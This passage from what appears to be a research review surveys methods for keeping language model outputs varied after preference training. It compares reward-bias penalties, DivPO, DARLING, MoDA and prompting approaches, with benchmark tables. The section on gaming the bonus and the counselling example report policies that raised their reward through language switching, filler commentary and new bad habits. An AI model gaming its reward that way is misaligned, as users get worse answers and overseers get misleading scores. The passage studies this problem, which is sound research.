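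Fixed corrections also miss biases that nobody has thought of. Baldo and colleagues propose having a separate language model read samples from the policy every five training steps and write penalties for bad habits that the scorer seems to reward. A judge checks each new answer and subtracts 0.5 for every penalty that applies. The final creative writing benchmark score was 60.5 with the penalties and 54.8 without them. The benchmark grades stories rather than the differences between them, so it does not show how much variety the penalties preserved. The penalties also take effect only after a habit has appeared in several answers.

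Repairing the reward model itself was less successful. In a counselling task, the team added about 15,000 comparisons that penalised the habits it had found, then retrained the reward model. The new policy still got worse on the outside benchmark while its reward rose, mostly through different habits. Removing a reward model's known biases evidently does not make it safe to optimise against indefinitely.

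The best measurements of variety after correcting a reward model come from image generation. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a reward model that scores smooth, glossy pictures too highly. The model turns the prompt and the image into vectors and scores how well they match. The researchers noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image. Their method, D²-Align, learns a vector b that makes a similar adjustment without an added word.

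The method adds b to the prompt vector e and subtracts it from e, rescales both results to the same length, and calls them e₊ and e₋. The corrected prompt vector is

e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋)

with ω set to 1.5, which pushes the prompt beyond e₊. The team first learns b by maximising the corrected score of images while the generator stays fixed. It then freezes b and trains the generator against the corrected score.

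To measure variety, the team wrote 3,200 prompts asking for different faces, artistic styles, layouts, and lighting and colour. The table shows results for training against the same reward model. Lower is better for faces, and higher is better for the other rows.

| Variety in | Before preference training | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
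| Styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Lighting and colour | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO earned the highest reward and lost three quarters of its style coverage. D²-Align earned less reward than Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO but was at least as varied as the original generator on all four measures. Chen and colleagues designed both D²-Align and the measures. Because the prompts specify which attributes to generate, the test shows that the generator still follows different instructions. A chatbot could do that and still give the same metaphor to every user who asks for one. The correction also relies on a scorer that compares two vectors, so it would need redesigning for the usual text reward models, which process the prompt and answer together.

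### The cost of keeping disagreement

Scorers that preserve disagreement need more ratings. When raters are evenly split on a pair, the estimated split has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 25 raters and 29 points with three. A developer can still train a calibrated set of scorers on pairs with few ratings, because random errors average out over many pairs. But measuring the set's calibration is harder. If two thirds of people prefer A, even a perfect set has an expected squared error of 0.22 against single labels, because each label is either 0 or 1.

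User-level rewards need fewer ratings of each pair, but the developer has to link choices to individuals. Poddar and colleagues' method does not ask for age, nationality or other personal details, but the inferred z is still a profile of someone's preferences and could reveal sensitive information when prompts are about politics or religion. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward functions small, partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases.

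The hardest problem is telling taste from error. If 10% of raters choose a false answer because they missed a mistake, a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions must give 10% of its weight to functions that prefer the false answer. Picking a policy at random would then repeat the raters' mistake for some users. Asking the same raters again would help, since careless choices should change more often than tastes, but a misconception can be as stable as a taste. Written reasons, which Li and colleagues collected from screenwriters for their test pairs, could separate some errors from tastes, but they take much longer to collect than clicks.

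## Rewarding variety during training, or asking for it in the prompt

Separating raters' tastes from their errors requires ratings that few developers have. It is easier to keep the quality scorer and change how training uses its scores. Developers can choose different preference pairs for DPO, reward the model for answers that differ from its other answers, or change the training objective so that small differences in score matter less. They can also leave the model unchanged and ask for variety in the prompt.

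### Choosing rarer winners

A common way to build DPO pairs is to sample several answers from the model, score them, and set the best against the worst. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the DPO loss but choose the pair differently. For each prompt, their method, DivPO, does the following:

1. Sample N answers from the model and score each one with a reward model.
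2. Put every answer whose score lies within ρ percent of the top of the score range into a high pool, and every answer within ρ percent of the bottom into a low pool.
3. Take the rarest answer in the high pool as the preferred one.
4. Take the most common answer in the low pool as the rejected one.
5. Train on this pair with the usual DPO loss.

The developer can judge how rare an answer is by the probability the model assigns to it, by how often its words appear in the other answers, or by using a language model as a judge.

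Suppose a polished river metaphor scores 1.0, one about a weaver 0.8, one about a thief 0.5, a clumsy river metaphor 0.2 and one about a stapler in a swimming pool 0. Standard DPO would train the model to prefer the polished river to the stapler. With ρ at 30%, DivPO trains it to prefer the weaver to the clumsy river, so the polished river's small lead over the weaver no longer matters. But the new pair leaves out the stapler, so it doesn't teach the model that a strange answer can be bad. In one experiment, the team added pairs of valid and invalid answers to limit the loss of quality.

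In that experiment, Llama 3.1 8B generated random characters, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and across 10,000 outputs, the number of unique values per attribute averaged 24% of the number of valid answers. DPO that generated new answers throughout training cut this to 9%, while the equivalent version of DivPO raised it to 54%, with almost every answer valid. All valid characters earned the same reward, so more variety did not mean a lower reward here.

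Creative tasks involved more of a trade-off. When the models listed five keywords for a story with a given title, DivPO at ρ = 30% used 75% more distinct words than DPO, but its average reward was 6% lower. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, DivPO's lead in distinct words shrank to 15%, and its reward was about 2% lower. The paper's headline figure for "story diversity" comes from the keyword lists.

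*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) changes how much each pair of preferred and rejected answers counts in training. It multiplies a pair's DPO loss by δ, the average distance between the winning story and the other stories written for the same prompt, so a winner twice as far from the rest counts twice as much. The weighting never reverses a preference, so if readers consistently choose the conventional story over the strange one, the model still learns to favor the conventional one.

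The stories and votes came from the Reddit forum for writing prompts. This method has an advantage over DivPO because human stories can supply new ideas, while DivPO can only promote ideas that the model already produces. The team reports that its best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was about as varied as a collection of human writing and wrote about as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Quality fell when a prompt had too few stories, but higher-quality stories or a small change to the loss fixed this.

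### Rewarding answers for being different

Reinforcement learning can reward difference directly, because algorithms such as GRPO already sample a group of answers to each prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, DARLING, replaces the quality score of answer yᵢ with

r(x, yᵢ) × D(yᵢ)

where D is the share of the other answers in the group that differ from yᵢ in meaning, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier trained on human annotations decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Two jokes that both play on the double meaning of "bug" count as one idea, however differently they are worded.

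Suppose a group contains six river metaphors, one weaver and the stapler. The rivers and the weaver each have a quality score of 0.8, and the stapler has 0.1. Each river differs from two of the other seven answers, so its D is 0.29, while the weaver and the stapler both have a D of 1. Multiplying quality by D gives 0.23 for each river, 0.80 for the weaver and 0.10 for the stapler. Adding them gives 1.09, 1.80 and 1.10, so the stapler scores slightly higher than a good river metaphor, because an answer gets the full bonus for being different however bad it is. Multiplication avoids this because a quality score near zero cancels most of the bonus.

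Li, Zhang and colleagues give a more practical reason for multiplying. Quality and difference are measured on different scales, so in a plain sum one can far outweigh the other. The developer then has to rescale both and tune their weights. Multiplying avoids this tuning, but the result depends on where zero is, and Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 1 to every quality score would give the stapler a reward of 1.10 and each river only 0.51. Negative scores would be worse, because a larger D would then lower the reward. Multiplying therefore protects against bad answers only if the scorer puts them close to zero.

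The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real chatbot requests. The table shows the number of answers with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, and win rates on two benchmarks graded by GPT-4o.

| Reward | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing win rate (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 32% | 7% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 49% | 61% |
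| Quality only, without rescaling | 2.28 | 53% | 68% |
| Quality × unshared word sequences | 3.59 | 54% | 72% |
| Quality + difference in meaning | 5.23 | 53% | 69% |
| Quality × difference in meaning (DARLING) | 5.49 | 55% | 69% |

Adding the two terms worked almost as well as multiplying them once the researchers had put both on the same scale, so the advantage of multiplying is mostly convenience. GRPO normally divides the rewards in each group by their spread, which magnifies tiny and possibly random score differences between similar answers. DARLING omits this step. Omitting it from quality-only training (third row) produced most of DARLING's gain in win rate but hardly any of its gain in variety, which matters for the claim that rewarding variety also improves quality.

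On NoveltyBench, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model initially gave 2.95 distinct answers, compared with 2.31 after quality-only training and 4.26 after training with DARLING. DARLING also had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval (80% against 73%). The NoveltyBench counts somewhat overstate DARLING's gain in diversity, because its classifier learned from the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's. DARLING also scored higher on a separate creative-writing benchmark judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, particularly for originality and avoiding clichés.

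One variant of this reward, in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), scores the variety of a whole group of answers at once, using the determinant of a table of their similarities. Another, the baseline in *Creative Priming*, multiplies quality by diversity and, optionally, by each answer's distance from a fixed reference set. The distance factor could help with the sameness between companies' chatbots. The diversity score alone doesn't address this sameness, because a model can score high by always producing the same varied set, even if every other chatbot produces that set too.

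### How a policy can game the bonus

The fourth row of the table shows the results of a bonus based on differences in wording instead of meaning. It rewards each answer for the share of its four-word sequences that no other answer contains. The judges liked the resulting answers as much as DARLING's, but the answers expressed fewer distinct ideas. In mathematics, the policy learned to earn the bonus by switching into another language or commenting on how hard the problem was, which produced unique word sequences without changing the solution. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 22.5% of competition problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% for quality-only training and 26.9% for DARLING.

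A classifier of meaning closes that loophole, but the policy still has an incentive to produce irrelevant answers, because they differ in meaning from every relevant one. Only the quality scorer can stop it from doing so. General-purpose scorers are poor at telling creative text from merely competent text, and a scorer that also overrated polished nonsense would let the policy earn the bonus with irrelevant answers.

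### Changing the objective

Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights in Soft Preference Learning, which maximises

average of r(x, y) + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π₀)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is large when the policy's answers are improbable under the reference model. The exact solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y) / α)

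Setting α equal to β gives the usual result. In the earlier 80–20 example, the majority's answer makes up 99.9999% of the outputs at α = 0.1, 99.9% at α = 0.2 and 80% at α = 1. A larger α also weakens the reference model's influence, which can make bad answers more common. For example, if β is 0.1 and an absurd answer is a million times rarer than a sensible one under the reference model, then with equal rewards it is a thousand times rarer at α = 0.2 and only four times rarer at α = 1. Slocum and colleagues found that quality started to fall at high values of α and that the method worked best with α well below 1.

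Soft Preference Learning differs from raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of individual tokens. At a high temperature, every step carries some risk of a nonsensical token, and one such token can derail the rest of the text. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole answers, so the better ones remain more likely. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with this method on HH-RLHF wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. With α at twice β, variety rose about as much as it did under DPO at a temperature of 1.4, but with far fewer garbled words. The gain looks fairly shallow in the sample stories. Both DPO doctors are called Amelia, while those from Soft Preference Learning are called Alanna and Emma, but all four are watching over a sick relative in hospital.

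Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), by GX-Chen and colleagues, works backwards from the policy they want. Written as a score gap, their condition for two answers to be equally likely is

r(A) − r(B) = β × log(π₀(B) / π₀(A))

MARA raises the reward of each good but improbable answer, aiming to make it as common as a good answer that the reference model already favours. If the reference model is three times as likely to produce the river as the weaver and β is 0.1, the weaver needs a reward 0.11 higher. This resembles the correction for typicality bias, but it applies only to good answers and aims for equal frequency. The paper reports more variety with no loss of quality, for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

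The results then depend on which answers count as good. Once the weaver and river answers both qualify, the difference in their quality no longer affects how often they appear. Gibberish that the scorer wrongly rates as good would also become as common as the river answer, and the rarer it was before, the larger its boost.

Sinha and colleagues found that common outcomes gain probability faster than equally good rare ones. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the share of the sampled group that reached the same outcome. If a group has six river answers and two weaver answers, each with a reward of 1, each river answer receives 1.33 and each weaver answer receives 4. In theory, the policy ends up producing each outcome in proportion to its reward. If weaver answers had a reward of 0.9 and river answers 0.8, they would make up 53% and 47% of the answers,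 so a small difference in reward would lead to only a small difference in frequency.

Proportional shares can also give bad answers a large part of the output. Twenty different absurd metaphors, each with a reward of 0.1, would together make up 54% of the outputs. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, the method cut the error in the policy's distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the error fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Sinha and colleagues also report gains in generating scientific hypotheses and molecules without a loss of performance. Checking whether two grid positions are the same outcome is easy, but checking this for metaphors would require something like DARLING's classifier.

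### Numbered roles and a quality gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one policy to answer differently depending on a number in its instructions. For each prompt, the policy writes six answers, each after being told that it is a different numbered role. Nobody describes the roles. The policy has to work out for itself what should distinguish role 3 from role 4, because the reward is

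λ₁ × quality + λ₂ × gate × distance to the most similar other answer − penalties

where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The gate is 1 if the answer's score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold varies by prompt and starts from the lowest score among five answers by the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their highest and average scores. An answer below it earns nothing for being different. Measuring the distance to the nearest answer also prevents two roles from sharing an idea while the other four make the group look varied. The penalties cover excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role number, all of which increase measured difference without adding an idea.

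The gate seems to matter. A version that rewarded only difference produced the most varied answers, but its accuracy collapsed when the roles were switched on. Versions that added the two rewards were very sensitive to the weight on difference. Training also increased variety beyond what prompting achieved, as the trained model's answers were 77% further apart than those of the untrained model given the same role numbers.

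The main experiment used Qwen3 8B, with and without letting it reason before answering. The table compares the original model with MoDA. Variety is the average embedding distance, and quality is on each benchmark's own scale.

| Task | Distance, no reasoning | Quality, no reasoning | Distance, with reasoning | Quality, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied everyday requests (NoveltyBench) | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
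| Hypotheses from data (HypoBench) | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| Ideas for future papers (PreScience) | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

The NoveltyBench result without reasoning is impressive because both variety and quality rose. With reasoning, variety grew even more, but quality fell by almost a third. The paper also tested prompts held out from the *Artificial Hivemind* collection, where the distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48 without reasoning and from 0.14 to 0.91 with it. If this distance is one minus the cosine similarity, 0.91 means that answers to the same prompt were about as different as answers to unrelated prompts usually are. Some probably went off topic. The quality figure reported for these prompts doesn't show whether they did, because it measures the model's accuracy on benchmarks such as school mathematics,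 not the quality of the varied answers.

In one of the paper's examples, the original model was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's roles gave six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. This is real variety, but a recent crime novel such as *The Night Fire* is a doubtful answer to that question, and four titles containing "night" suggest that the policy had learned an easy way to vary its answers.

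It is too early to rank the methods. Li, Zhang and colleagues found DARLING better than DivPO in both variety and quality, while *Forty Shades of Blue* found the reverse on the Hivemind prompts. Each paper's own method came first in its tests.

### New ideas or new wording

The evidence for new ideas is strongest for short answers, where a different city, shade of blue or brand of wallet is a different answer. It is weaker for longer writing because Lanchantin and colleagues counted words in their stories, and embedding distance measures differences in content and wording together.

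*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines the emotional arc of stories, meaning how their mood rises and falls, and the type of opening they use. The range of both remained narrow even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A model could therefore vary its characters, settings and vocabulary while still relying on much the same emotional arcs and types of opening.

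Human judgements are more encouraging. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) fine-tuned a model on example answers, without rewarding difference, to teach it to mark certain passages and write them more like a base model. Annotators rated its stories more creative than the ordinary fine-tuned model's in 70.3% of cases. Chung and colleagues also had people compare their model with GPT-4o and standard DPO, and the results supported their claim that its answers were more diverse and of similar quality.

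### Asking for variety in the prompt

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed alongside their account of typicality bias, needs no training. The user asks for five metaphors about time instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability, and then picks one at random or chooses a favourite. They reason that a model narrowed by fine-tuning gives the most typical reply to any request. For a single metaphor about time, that reply is the river, but for a range of metaphors it is a list, which should come closer to the range in the pretraining data.

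Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that asking a model for several answers with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, with larger gains for more capable models. The probabilities the model writes down may not match how often it would actually produce each answer. A model asked for five metaphors may also give every user the same five.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried something simpler. They reworded the request "Write a metaphor about" a topic in five ways, using the same 12 topics and 15 models as before. One version only added the word "creative". Another asked the model to work out what most language models would write and then take a different approach. The most effective version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

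All five versions raised the variety of the embeddings. With the poet prompt, the effective number of dimensions that one model's answers occupied rose from 17.4 to 28.9, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models together. Longer answers do not explain the increase, because the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

There is much less evidence of new ideas. A language model sorted the answers by idea, and under the strongest prompts the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The share of answers the labelling model could not classify also doubled, from 20% to around 40%. Some of those may be highly original metaphors, and others may not make much sense. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so we cannot tell which of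 the unusual answers were creative.

### Whether the remedy has to come from training

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues argued for a remedy in training, mainly on the grounds that one sampling rule, min-p, had failed. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the paper never showed that any change to training would work, and that min-p was a poor test. Their earlier re-analysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

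These are good objections to the argument in *Artificial Hivemind*, but they do not show that prompting is enough. Since then, evidence has appeared that training can help, including MoDA's results on the Hivemind prompts. *Forty Shades of Blue* also makes one of the few direct comparisons with a prompting method, String Seed of Thought. In this method, the model invents a random string and uses it to choose an answer. On Qwen3 8B with reasoning, String Seed of Thought raised the average distance across four tasks from 0.17 to 0.23, while MoDA reached 0.70. It also lowered quality on NoveltyBench from 4.90 to 0.46, a far larger drop than MoDA's. The comparison comes from MoDA's developers and does not include verbalized sampling or the poet prompt.

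The best argument for changing the model, which Jiang and colleagues also make, is that defaults matter. Most people probably type a plain request and read the one answer they get. They won't ask for a probability distribution, and they can't know that thousands of others got the same metaphor.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer that a provider can ask for variety itself, either in the hidden system prompt or by rewriting the user's request before the model sees it. This is a strong reply because it shows that the importance of defaults is a reason for the provider to act, but not a reason to prefer training. A system prompt is also easy to change or remove, while retraining is slow and only the developer can do it.

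Either way, the provider has to decide when variety is wanted. An instruction to be startling would annoy someone who asks for a date of birth, and so would a model trained to vary every answer. MoDA requires training but leaves this decision to the prompt. The model behaves as usual unless the prompt contains a role number, so someone who types a plain request gets the extra variety only if the provider's software adds the number.

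A shared prompt may do less to reduce the similarity between different companies' chatbots. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the rewordings clearly made each model's own answers more varied, but the increase in differences between models was weaker and disappeared on one of the three measures. If every chatbot avoids the most common answer in the same way, many of them may give the same second choice.
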